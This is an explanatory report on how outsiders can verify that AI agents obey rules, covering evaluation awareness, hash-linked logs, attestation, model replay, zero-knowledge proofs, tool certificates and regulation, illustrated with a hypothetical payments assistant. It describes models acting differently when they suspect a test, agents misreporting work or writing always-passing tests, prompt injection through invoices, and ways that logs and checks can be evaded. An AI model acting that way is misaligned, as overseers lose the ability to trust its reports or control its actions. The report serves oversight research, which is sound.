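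Current models pick up clues that they are being tested. According to *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), Needham and colleagues found in 2025 that leading models could tell test transcripts from real ones better than chance, though less well than a simple human baseline. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that internal activity differed between test and deployment prompts in all six models it examined. It also describes an outside evaluator who declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested.

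It is less clear whether this recognition changes behaviour. In *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark in which models control simulated robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes where it suspected a test and in 39% of those where it didn't. The suspicion may not have caused the difference, because obviously dangerous tasks might both look more like tests and be easier to refuse. In one episode, a model reasoned that it was probably in a test and that refusing might be correct, but then carried out the dangerous instruction.

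*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that Knecht and colleagues added and removed statements about being tested in models' written reasoning, and found at most small effects on the models' answers. This is reassuring about what models write down, but the same paper cites evidence that knowledge about evaluations, picked up in training, may make models act more safely even when they never mention a test. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model may instead behave worse in a test because it realises that its actions have no real consequences.

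Testers can make tests look more like real use. Santos-Grueiro proves that if the context carries information I about whether the agent is in a test, the probability of any action can differ between tests and use by at most √(2I). With I = 0.005, the difference is at most 10 percentage points. A claim of one violation in a thousand would need a limit of 0.1 points, which requires I to be at most 0.0000005. Realistic tests therefore help, but this bound supports claims about rare violations only if the tests are almost impossible to distinguish from real use.

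Santos-Grueiro favours examining the model's internal activity as well as its behaviour, but does not claim that current tools are good enough for a guarantee. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes how Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved in a test as it did with real users. They knew what behaviour to look for because they had trained it in. A tester with an unfamiliar model would not know this, and an outside tester often has no access to the model's internals.

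The gate for P2 avoids this problem. For P1, the deployer can review a random sample of the assistant's real runs after they finish. Nothing in a run can then reveal whether someone will review it, so the clean-run bound applies to the period the sample was drawn from, as long as the reviewers recognise violations. The bound doesn't cover situations that haven't arisen yet, such as the first email from an attacker who has worked out what the judge will miss.

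## Evidence that outsiders can check

A reviewer who samples an agent's past runs has to rely on records that the company operating the agent usually keeps. A customer, auditor or regulator who doesn't simply trust that company needs evidence the company could not have altered or invented. The usual starting point is a log that reveals tampering.

### How a log reveals changes

A hash function turns any piece of data into a short code, called a hash. Changing one character of the data produces a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same one. In a hash-linked log, each entry's hash also depends on the hash before it. The design in *aiAuthZ* (2026) computes the hash of entry n as

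hₙ = SHA-256(hₙ₋₁, n, entryₙ),

where SHA-256 is a standard hash function.

Suppose the payments assistant has no gate. Entry 1 of its log records a transfer of 300 euros to the plumber, and entry 3 records another of 250 on the same day. Together they break P2, the limit of 500 euros per recipient per day, so the operator changes the 250 in entry 3 to 150.

1. An auditor recomputes h₃ from the altered entry and finds that it doesn't match the stored h₃.
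2. The operator could replace h₃ too, but h₄ depends on the old h₃, so the mismatch moves to entry 4.
3. The operator could recompute every later hash, but that changes the last hash in the log. An auditor who received the last hash before the alteration will notice.

A company can rewrite its entire log undetected if nobody outside the company holds an earlier hash. *aiAuthZ* therefore lets operators store the latest hash in an outside system, and *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) regularly records a commitment to its log's state on a blockchain. Operators using *aiAuthZ* can still delete old personal data, because its chain covers hashes of the content, not the content itself.

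A digital signature shows who produced the log. Only the holder of a private key can create the signature, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. This stops strangers from forging entries, but an operator who holds the key can sign a rewritten log as easily as the original.

### What a valid log can leave out

The chain protects an entry only after the logging program has written it. If the program never records the 250-euro transfer, the remaining entries still link correctly. If it records 150 euros from the start, the log contains a correct hash of a false entry.

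In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to the log of a coding agent called aider, then made the agent's harness, the program around the model, write false records. The chain verified in all 28 runs, including 14 in which the harness left out a reply from the model and 14 in which it inserted a sentence the model never produced.

Records can also be incomplete by accident. The coding agent SWE-agent accepts only one tool call per turn. When a model sends several, the harness rejects the reply and records neither the reply nor the rejection. Calls were missing from the records of 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5, either for this reason or for one other. The rejected calls never ran, so omitting them distorts the record of what the model proposed but not of what the agent did.

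Reading a record carefully is a poor substitute for checking it against a second source. Dai and colleagues made one change to each of 115 records and asked readers whether anyone had altered them. One AI examiner flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals. Groups of three human readers, deciding by majority, flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the originals.

### A second record

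Dai and colleagues also recorded the messages between the harness and the model in a ledger kept outside the harness. They compared this ledger with the agent's record to find omissions (items only in the ledger) and inventions (items only in the record). On the GPT-5.5 runs, with the comparison rules fixed in advance, this method found 64 of 66 alterations and flagged none of the 84 unaltered records.

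None of the 16 agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined keeps a record that outsiders can check without trusting the software that runs the agent. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 71 works in *From Agent Traces to Trust* and found that few report traces with protection against tampering.

In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao and colleagues (2026) show what a second record has to contain. In their hypothetical example, a firm claims that a person approves every external email its agent sends. To make this checkable, the firm has to specify the exact policy, the emails and period it covers, the records that would settle the claim and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The revised claim is that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March had prior approval for that recipient and file, recorded on a separate authorisation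 server.

The signature on the agent's log is valid, and the log lists three such emails, but the mail gateway delivered four. The fourth does not yet refute the claim, because a person may have sent it from the same account. For one of the three logged emails, the agent's log shows that a user confirmed it in the chat window, but the authorisation server has no matching approval. If the server's log is complete, that email alone refutes the claim.

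Zhao and colleagues prove that no reliable method can confirm that every action an agent took complied if its operator could have left out a violation without changing any independent record. Signatures and hash chains on the operator's own log don't help, because the log would verify whether or not it included the violation.

P2 does well by this standard because the bank keeps its own record of every payment. An auditor with a complete bank statement can add up the transfers to each account without consulting the agent's log. If the user also makes payments from the account the assistant uses, the assistant needs its own banking credential so that the bank can tell their payments apart. A mail server can likewise keep its own record of the recipients in P1, but somebody still has to judge whether each email contained personal data.

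### Attempts and outcomes

Even a complete log of a gate's decisions may not show what happened next. Microsoft's toolkit, for example, logs attempts and verdicts but not outcomes. The service that receives a call is better placed to report the outcome. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that this service sign a receipt with its own key, encrypt it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publish it in a public log. The receipt contains hashes of the request and the response, the time, and a status of "success", "error" or "denied". Neither the agent nor its operator can forge a receipt without the service's key.

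A receipt marked "success" shows only that the service considered the action successful. The web service in Microsoft's example, which returns outdated data, would presumably sign such a receipt. Figuera also acknowledges that a service could collude with the operator, that an action which bypasses participating services leaves no receipt, and that services currently have no reason to issue receipts. A bank may be an exception, since it already has to account for every payment.

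### Proof that particular code ran

The guarantee for P2 in the first section had a gap because only the operator could confirm that the gate's code was running. Secure hardware can let outsiders confirm this too, through remote attestation. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) built a version for agents whose developers want to keep their code private.

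1. The developer loads a published program containing the safety filter into an enclave, an isolated area that the rest of the computer can't read or modify. The hardware platform computes the program's hash.
2. The program loads the private agent and passes its inputs and outputs through the filter.
3. The platform signs a document containing the program's hash and a hash of the user's request and the agent's response.
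4. The user computes the hash of the published program, compares it with the signed one, and checks the platform's signature.

This proves that the response came from a run of the named program. The user has to trust the hardware platform (Amazon's, in this case) and any outside model the program calls. The program must also have no flaw that lets the private agent bypass the filter. For P2, the document could show that the approved gate was running, but not that the assistant had no other route to the bank.

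The filter may also work poorly. Llama Guard 3, which Jin and colleagues used, caught only 54% of unsafe content in their test. A dishonest developer can study a published filter to find ways around it. Jin and colleagues warn that proving the filter ran does not prove safety.

Attestation is harder to interpret when the code is secret, because users can't tell from a hash what the code does. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a remedy in which a language model inspects the code inside an enclave and attaches its report to the code's hash. The user then has to trust the model's judgement, which can be wrong.

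The enclave made responses and filter checks 25% to 38% slower, and each signed document took another 0.1 seconds. The server cost 18.5 times as much per hour as the very cheap machine it was compared with, a difference of only about 18 cents an hour. *AgenTEE* (2026) reports an overhead below 5.15% on Arm hardware for personal devices. Of the methods beyond logging, attestation is the closest to ordinary use because cloud providers already sell the necessary hardware, but these systems for agents are still research prototypes.

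### Replaying the model

An outsider may also want to know whether the operator used the model it declared or, for example, substituted a cheaper one to save money. One way to check is to rerun the declared model on the recorded input and compare the outputs.

Language models normally choose each token partly at random, so the checker's output can differ from the operator's even when the operator is honest. *DiFR* (2025) reduces these differences by having both use the same random seed. The method could distinguish a model from a compressed version almost perfectly within 300 tokens. According to *Causal Agent Replay* (2026), the outputs of many hosted models vary even with the randomness setting at zero, partly because the provider processes different users' requests together.

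*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) measured how much repeated answers from the same model vary, comparing them character by character for nine models. On average, 98.7% of characters matched for Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 16.9% for Kimi K2.5. Answers from different models matched on 11.4% of characters. The best cut-off for telling models apart was 14.6%, which is so close to Kimi's average that it would probably reject many of Kimi's honest answers.

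Passing more replays makes substitution less likely. If an operator passes n replays of randomly chosen prompts, Zhou shows with 99% confidence that the share of prompts on which its model would fail the check is at most

1 − 0.01^(1/n).

For 100 replays this is 4.5%. The reasoning and its weakness are the same as for clean test runs in the previous section, since an attacker may need only one rare prompt. Zhou did detect at least 90% of altered models with hidden triggers in every test configuration, because the alteration had also changed their ordinary answers. A more careful attacker might avoid those changes.

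Replay requires an authentic record of the input and access to the same version of the model. Checking every run takes about as much computing as the runs themselves, so auditors would probably check a sample. The method is still experimental for hosted models and depends on the provider's cooperation. It also can't detect prompt injection. If a malicious invoice led the declared model to propose a bad transfer, the model would probably propose the same transfer in a faithful replay, and the run would pass the check.

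### Proving a check without revealing the data

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (Gopalakrishna, 2026) uses one to show that a client's trading order is below a limit without disclosing the order's size. The same method would suit P2 if a company wanted to show compliance without publishing its payments.

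It begins with a commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. For an amount v, the prover picks a random number r and publishes

C = vG + rH,

where G and H are fixed public elements of a mathematical group. Nobody can work out v from C, and the prover can't later claim that C contained a different amount. Commitments can also be added and subtracted without opening them.

Let s be the amount the plumber has already received today, and let a be the new transfer. The gate publishes commitments Cₛ and Cₐ. Anyone can compute 500G − Cₛ − Cₐ, which is a commitment to 500 − s − a, the amount left under the limit. The gate proves that both a and this remainder lie between zero and some large maximum. This shows that s + a is at most 500 and rules out the negative transfer that broke the earlier gate.

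In Gopalakrishna's tests, a proof about one order took 6.2 milliseconds to create and 1.0 to check, which is fast enough for almost any agent. But the proof covers only the numbers the gate committed to. If the gate commits to s = 0 when the plumber has already received 400 euros, a transfer of 250 passes. Gopalakrishna proposes that attested code read the value directly from the source and tie its attestation to the proof. This still requires the source to be correct, and it has been tested only with simulated attestation.

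Gabbay (2026), in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, proposes extending this approach to any policy that can be written as a formal condition, so that each action carries its own proof. Proving that a language model computed its answer correctly takes much longer, about 15 minutes for one run of a model with 13 billion parameters, according to Gopalakrishna. Proofs about a simple limit are therefore practical in 2026, at least in prototypes, while proofs about a model's computation are too slow for an agent that makes hundreds of calls. The main protocols for connecting agents also lack a standard place to attach a proof.

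### Certificates tied to an agent's tools

An outsider who has checked an agent also needs to know whether it has changed since. Ordinary digital certificates identify an agent but stay valid even if somebody gives it a new tool. Zhou proposes a capability-bound certificate, signed by a person or organisation, that lists the agent's model, its tools and their permissions, and the limits on how it may delegate work.

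The list contains each tool's name, version and permissions, and a hash of its code. The certificate includes a hash of the whole list. When the agent asks to use a protected service, a verifier hashes the agent's current list and compares the result with the hash in the certificate. If somebody has added a browser to the payments assistant, the hashes differ and the verifier refuses access until somebody authorises a new certificate. New messages and memories don't affect the hash.

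Zhou distinguishes between what an agent can do and what it did, and the certificate covers only the first. It could show that the assistant has a `transfer` tool and no browser, but not whom the assistant paid. To record what the agent did, Zhou adds a hash-linked ledger in which both parties sign each interaction, and uses replay or attestation to check that the declared model produced the output. An outsider learns little from the list of abilities if it includes a shell, since a shell can run almost any program.

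The comparison is reliable only if the list of current tools is accurate. In a version that keeps parts of the certificate private, the agent computes the current hash itself, so a compromised agent could presumably submit its old list. When a tool's code is secret, the hash covers only its public description, so the vendor can change the code without invalidating the certificate. To avoid constant re-signing, Zhou suggests certificates that accept a range of tool versions and renew automatically, which seems to weaken the rule that someone must approve every change.

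### One unverifiable link

Zhou also proves a theorem about agents that pass work to one another. Suppose an agent that reads invoices sends an amount to an agent that makes payments. If nobody can verify the first agent's computation, it may have run a different model and produced a false amount. Replaying the second agent's computation would show that it processed the amount correctly, but not where the amount came from. The same holds for every later agent in the chain, however easy each one is to verify.

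A missing ledger entry has the same effect, because nobody can replay an agent without an authentic record of its input. Zhou therefore recommends using highly reproducible models in the middle of a chain. Where that isn't possible, a person or attested hardware can check the work at that point.

The theorem concerns where an output came from, not whether it is acceptable. A gate at the end of the chain can still enforce P2, because that requires only the recipient, the amount and the day's total. But the gate can't check whether the invoice agent read the amount correctly.

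The certificates and ledger add little delay. Checking a certificate took 0.097 milliseconds, and writing a ledger entry took 0.448. In a test with five agents and real model calls, all the checks together added about 10 milliseconds to a run of roughly 60 seconds, or less than 0.02%. That figure can't include the time spent replaying the models, which Zhou did afterwards. The system detected all seven staged attacks and raised no false alarms in 90 ordinary runs.

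Zhou states that no party can delete ledger entries undetected, but assumes that the company operating the ledger won't leave any out. An outsider who doubts the company can't rely on that assumption. Zhou suggests that several operators could share the ledger, or independent monitors could compare copies of it.

### Comparing declarations with behaviour

A certificate can list an agent's tools correctly even if the agent uses them for the wrong tasks. Red Hat's *Auditing behavioral compliance* (2026) introduces AgentTrust, an open-source tool that tests whether an agent keeps to its published description. For an agent that declares it looks up current weather, AgentTrust generates three sorts of request:

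- requests within its scope, such as the weather in Paris;
- requests clearly outside it, such as scheduling a meeting;
- near misses, such as how much snow fell in Boston last winter.

A language model scores each answer from 0 to 1. If the agent's internal traces are available, AgentTrust also checks which tools it used. For example, an agent might call a tool it never declared and then refuse to schedule a meeting, and the answer alone would not reveal the call. A single call to an undeclared tool reduces the agent's whole trust score to zero. Using a declared tool for an out-of-scope request halves the score for that answer. If an agent answers a question about today's weather without calling any tool, the answer scores zero because the agent must have relied on its training instead of live data.

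Red Hat reports that violations cluster around near misses but gives no detection rates. It acknowledges that the judge may share the agent's weaknesses and that the tests may never trigger a rarely used tool. The traces can also be incomplete, as in SWE-agent, and an agent that recognises a test may behave differently in real use. AgentTrust is therefore more useful for finding false declarations than for confirming true ones.

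An agent's statements about its own work need checking too. A proposal from August 2026 would have the harness accept a task as finished only when the agent supplies evidence, such as test results, captured logs or a list of changed files. This would catch an agent that says it ran tests when it didn't. But an agent that cheats on tasks might also write a test that always passes, so the harness should collect the evidence itself where it can. For a payment, it could get the transaction record from the bank instead of accepting the agent's summary.

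### A valid receipt for a wrong payment

Suppose the plumber has received 200 euros today and the assistant proposes another 250. The gate allows the transfer and signs a receipt that lists the specification version, account number, date, earlier total, new amount, payment reference and the hash of the previous receipt.

A customer can check the receipt's signature, add up the earlier receipts to see whether they total 200, and confirm that adding the new transfer of 250 keeps the total within the limit of 500. If the gate had approved two simultaneous transfers against the same total, both receipts would show the same starting total. Attestation could show that the approved gate code produced the receipt, and a zero-knowledge proof could replace the amounts, but even with both, a payment with a valid receipt could still be wrong.

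| What went wrong | Why the receipt is still valid | What could reveal the problem |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant also paid the plumber 300 euros through a browser | The gate never recorded that payment | The bank's record of all payments |
| The plumber received more through a second account | The specification counts each account separately | A record of who owns each account |
| The payment software resent the order after a delay, and the bank paid twice | The gate signed before the payment took place | The bank's record of completed payments |
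| The user had revoked access by telephone | The receipt covers P2, not P3 | A record of the call |
| The invoice was forged | P2 doesn't depend on whether the user owes the money | The plumber, or the user's own records of the work |

In the first three cases, the plumber may have received more than 500 euros that day, even though every signature and sum on the receipt is correct. A signed record from the bank would show the browser payment and the duplicate. To detect the second account, the bank or the user would also have to know that both accounts belong to the same plumber.

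## What laws, standards and audits can establish

A customer can compare the gate's receipts with the bank's records only if somebody keeps both and lets the customer see them. Public bodies have started to set out what organisations running agents should control and record, but most of what they had published by December 2026 was advice. The EU's binding duties on logging and human oversight start in December 2027 and cover only certain uses. None of these documents requires proof that an agent will follow its rules.

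### Advice from six cyber agencies

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, by the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies, advises organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly until security practices, testing methods and standards mature. Until then, it puts containment and the ability to undo actions ahead of efficiency. It recommends agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive. For repetitive work, it suggests considering other solutions, including dropping the process altogether.

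Read strictly, this advice rules out the payments assistant, which reads a private inbox and moves money. P2 alone is not enough for its deployer to call the task low-risk, because it limits what each recipient can get, not what the assistant can spend in total. An assistant that obeys P2 could still pay 500 euros to each of 100 strangers in a day, so the deployer would also need a limit on the day's total.

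The agencies have little confidence in current tests. They warn that results can change with small differences in wording, vary between scenarios and reflect only part of real use, which can make reliable validation "nearly impossible". They therefore concentrate on controls and records:

- The system should check an agent's permissions at every call, not once when it starts.
- The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval.
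- A person should approve any high-impact action in advance, and review any request to delete logs.
- Agents should run where they cannot write to the logs.
- Agents should prove cryptographically that they are running the expected code.

The last item, attestation, comes closest to a demand for proof, though only of which code is running.

One of the agencies' scenarios shows why they don't rely on records alone. A company gives a procurement agent broad access to its finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, then uses it to change contracts and approve payments. Even a complete log can delay detection, because it attributes every action to a trusted agent and the activity looks legitimate.

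The guidance is not law. CISA (2026), the US cyber security agency and one of the co-authors, presents its contents as recommendations.

### NIST on identity and incidents

The US standards agency NIST started an initiative on agent standards in February 2026. According to ExecutiveGov, its aims include industry-led standards, open-source protocols and research on agent security and identity. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), published the same month, proposed a project to show how existing identity standards can apply to agents.

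Identity matters for P3, the rule that the assistant sends nothing after the user revokes access. If the user has lent the assistant their own password, the bank can't tell which of them made a payment, and the user can't shut the assistant out without changing the password. NIST criticised this practice in August, according to @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*. It also warned against long-lived access keys, giving an agent all of its user's permissions, and relying on frequent approval prompts, which cause approval fatigue. As an alternative to constant prompts, it described a "flight plan", a range of actions that somebody approves in advance. NIST says many of these problems have troubled identity management for decades.

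In October NIST followed with ten design principles, which Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises. Each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and its actions should go into a tamper-evident record that it cannot alter. The principles also separate what an agent may do from what it decides to try, which is the purpose of a gate. NIST acknowledges that today's standards and technology do not fully meet every principle, so a vendor's claim to meet all ten warrants scrutiny.

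NIST also worked with CISA and the National Security Agency on ten voluntary practices for handling incidents, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents. The agencies advise designing controls on the expectation that agents will often find and exploit weaknesses. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that their new term, "SI control incident", refers to an agent taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's policies or controls. Unauthorised financial transactions are one example. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term US agencies must now use for AI.

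"Uninstructed" excludes actions that an attacker induced. If the assistant overpays the plumber of its own accord, that could be a control incident, but if hidden text in an invoice caused the overpayment, it is primarily an ordinary security incident. A company could therefore truthfully report no control incidents in a year when prompt injection cost its customers a lot of money.

NIST's documents are not binding either, but the law firm Pillsbury notes that they often influence what supervisors expect and what buyers require. A deployer may first encounter them as a requirement in a contract.

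### The EU AI Act and a draft US law

The EU AI Act imposes binding duties on those who provide or deploy "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring and some kinds of biometric identification. Annex I covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed the start of the main duties to 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I, partly because the technical standards that companies need were late.

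Systems already on the market by those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Agent vendors replace the underlying model every few months, so a deployer may have to ask a lawyer whether a new model counts as a significant change in design.

*Article 12* of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires that high-risk systems be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and to monitor the system in use. The article lists specific contents only for remote biometric identification, where the logs must include details such as the time of each use and the people who verified the result. It does not mention hash chains, signatures or a second record outside the operator's control.

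The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Someone who discovers a wrong payment after seven months may find the log is gone.

Article 26 also requires deployers to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers who have reason to think that the system presents a risk must suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities. These duties don't require a person to approve each action, which is probably wise, because the testers in Anthropic's experiment rarely refused a dangerous command. But a company could technically comply by giving a well-trained employee more prompts than they can review carefully.

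The payments assistant probably isn't a high-risk system under the AI Act, because paying invoices is not among the listed uses. Someone who uses it to pay their own household bills isn't a "deployer", because the Act's definition excludes personal, non-professional use. Data protection and payment law still apply, but the Act's logging duty would not, even though the assistant can spend its user's savings. That duty would apply to an agent that sorts job applications.

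The draft US SAFE AI Act relies more on liability. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that the Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties and place government evaluators inside AI companies. The Act is a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

Liability of this kind gives a developer a reason to prevent harm without prescribing how. It might not help the assistant's user, though. A stranger whose personal data the assistant emails to the wrong address is clearly a third party, but a user whose own money the assistant misdirects may not be. The claim would also be against the model's developer, even if the harm occurred because a deployer forgot to switch on the gate.

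### How many agents meet these expectations

The best independent survey of products is the *2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which covers 30 prominent agents using public documents and correspondence with developers. It found no published results from internal safety tests for 25 of them, and no information about testing by outsiders for 23. Developers may have run tests without publishing them, so these figures show how little a customer can check, not how many agents are unsafe. The index also describes products as their developers supply them, so it doesn't cover gates that a deployer may have added or removed.

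Evidence about deployers is thinner. *From Delegation to Action Approval* reports that 20% of developers logged or audited their agents' actions, which suggests that many would fail even a basic record-keeping rule. Surveys by companies that sell governance software are weaker evidence still, because respondents describe their own controls and the seller gains if the results look alarming.

### Three kinds of audit

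When a company says an auditor has approved its agent, the auditor may have examined how the company manages the agent, tested the gate, or checked what the agent did. P2 shows how much the results of these checks can differ.

In an audit of the management process, the auditor reads documents and interviews staff, and might check that somebody is responsible for P2, that a manager approved the specification, and that staff review changes to it. Companies are audited this way for certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. Help Net Security's *How to use NIST and ISO frameworks to govern AI agents* (2026) applies the standard to agents by recommending that companies register each one, review it periodically, set temporary agents to expire, and trace every meaningful action to an identity. These are sensible habits, but the standard does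 not contain P2 or any other limit on what an assistant may pay, because the company chooses its own rules and the auditor checks that it manages them.

To test a control, the tester tries to make the gate fail. The tester proposes a transfer of 250 euros after one of 300, a negative amount, two transfers at the same moment, and a transfer while the payment record is offline. The tester should also look for another route to the bank. Passing these tests doesn't show that the gate was running earlier in the audit period, so the auditor also needs the history of its settings for the whole period.

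To verify behaviour, an auditor gets the bank's complete list of payments made with the assistant's credential and totals them by account for each day. The auditor needs no knowledge of the gate or the model.

| What the auditor examined | What a clean certificate supports | What could still be true |
|---|---|---|
| Management process | The company had working procedures for approving, reviewing and retiring its agents | The gate is in trial mode and blocks nothing |
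| Control | One version of the gate blocked every forbidden transfer the tester tried | The assistant can also pay through a browser that the tester didn't find |
| Behaviour | The payments on the bank's list obeyed P2 during the period | There is no gate, and the assistant will break P2 next week |

A buyer who can get only one of these should probably choose based on what they need to know. The behaviour check is the best evidence about last quarter, while the control test is a better guide to next quarter. The management certificate is the weakest evidence about any particular payment, but only it shows whether anyone would repeat the other checks after an update.

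Under the AI Act, providers will assess most Annex III systems themselves. The only Annex III systems in the European Union's new list of categories for outside assessment bodies are biometric ones. The list puts agents in a residual category of "other emerging AI technologies", so a body may be able to seek designation to assess agents without having assessed many before.

### Safety or paperwork

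Supporters of mandatory controls can point to experiments in which controls worked, such as the tests of FORGE and Tether. Deployers have reasons to skip such controls, because a gate also blocks some useful work and the person who loses money or privacy when an agent fails is often someone else. A legal duty to use controls removes the advantage of skipping them. Duties to keep logs and report incidents help people outside the company, who might otherwise never learn that an agent had failed.

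Critics can reply that a law for thousands of different systems has to be general, and that general duties end up requiring whatever an inspector can see, such as a log, a policy or a named overseer. A company can have all of these while its gate is in trial mode and nobody reads the log. The EU's experience partly supports the critics. Its legislators concluded in 2026 that the AI Act had caused a heavier compliance burden than expected. A small company that spends money on documents has less to spend on a better gate. The legislators also replaced a duty to ensure that staff understand AI with a duty to take measures that support their learning.

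The EU's high-risk duties have not started, so nobody can yet settle this debate by comparing harm before and after them. The evidence on particular controls suggests that critics have the better case on human oversight, where a requirement can easily produce approvals that nobody thinks about. It supports the other side on separate credentials, spending limits and independent records, because an inspector can test these by trying to break them. A duty to pass such a test would be harder to meet with paperwork alone than a duty to have a policy. The test would not show whether the company had chosen the right limit, a problem that liability for actual harm could address better than inspection.

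### What a deployer can defend for P1, P2 and P3

Ray uses "certified" to mean only that a rule is enforced exactly, provided a fixed list of factual questions is answered correctly, or that average risk is bounded under stated statistical assumptions. Neither sense means that the agent is safe in every respect. P2 and P3 can be certified in the first sense, but P1 can be certified only in the second, unless the deployer replaces it with a stricter rule, such as letting the mail server deliver only to approved recipients. The table therefore lists P1 twice.

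| Rule | Strongest defensible claim | Evidence | Assumptions | Who can check it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1, approved recipients only | The assistant emailed nobody outside the approved list | The mail server's settings and delivery record | All the assistant's mail uses this server; approved addresses still belong to the right people | Anyone with the delivery record and the list | One delivery to an address not on the list |
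| P1, with a judge | At most a stated share of emails to unapproved recipients contained personal data | People's review of a random sample of sent emails | The sample is random; reviewers catch a known share of violations | An auditor who may read the emails | A second review that finds more violations than the bound allows |
| P2 | No account number received more than 500 euros from the assistant in a calendar day, fees excluded | The bank's payment record for the past; a proof of the gate's code for the future | The record is complete; the gate holds the only banking credential, handles one transfer at a time and has correct data | Anyone with the bank's record; anyone with the code can recheck the proof | One account with a daily total above 500 euros |
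| P3 | The assistant sent nothing after the bank and the mail service cancelled its credentials | Both services' own records | The assistant had no other credentials; nothing it had scheduled earlier was still waiting to go out | The user, with records from both services | One payment or email with a later time |

The claims about the past are stronger than those about the future because they depend on fewer assumptions. If the bank's list is complete, P2 held last quarter whether or not the gate worked. A claim about next quarter depends on every assumption in the row. Vassilev's theorem about adversarial prompts does not rule out such a claim, since the gate only has to add up amounts.

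For P1, a random sample from a fixed set of past emails has an advantage over test runs, because it supports a bound on the violation rate in that set even if the violations cluster. Suppose the assistant sent 20,000 emails to unapproved recipients, and reviewers found no personal data in a random 1,500. They could then be 95% confident that no more than about 0.2% of the emails contained a violation they could recognise. If they recognise only four violations in five, the bound on all violations rises to about 0.25%, so as many as 50 of the 20,000 emails could still have broken the rule.

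P3 depends on what counts as the moment of revocation. The user will think of the moment they asked for it, while the services' records show when the credentials were cancelled. An honest statement has to give both times and report anything the assistant sent between them. A deployer who also relies on a judge to block emails before they go out should add the details in Ray's reporting standard.

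An operator with invented but plausible figures could write:

> This statement covers version 4.2 of the payments assistant from 1 July to 30 September 2026. No account number received more than 500 euros from the assistant on any calendar day, fees excluded. An outside auditor confirmed this from the bank's complete list of payments made with the assistant's credential. The auditor also rechecked the proof that the gate enforces this limit whatever the model proposes. The limit will hold only while the gate has the sole banking credential, handles one transfer at a time, and has a correct clock and payment record. The assistant sent 20,000 emails to recipients who were not on the approved list. Reviewers read 1,500 of them, chosen at random, and found no personal data. If the reviewers recognise at least four in five violations, we are 95% confident that no more than 50 of the 20,000 emails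 contained personal data. We make no claim about emails after 30 September. Users revoked the assistant's access three times, and it sent nothing after the bank and the mail service cancelled its credentials. In one case the cancellation came four minutes after the user's request, and the assistant sent one email in that time, which broke our rule. We have not checked whether the payments were owed, or whether any recipient used more than one account. The auditor has the bank's and the mail service's records, and any customer may ask the auditor to check the entries that concern them.
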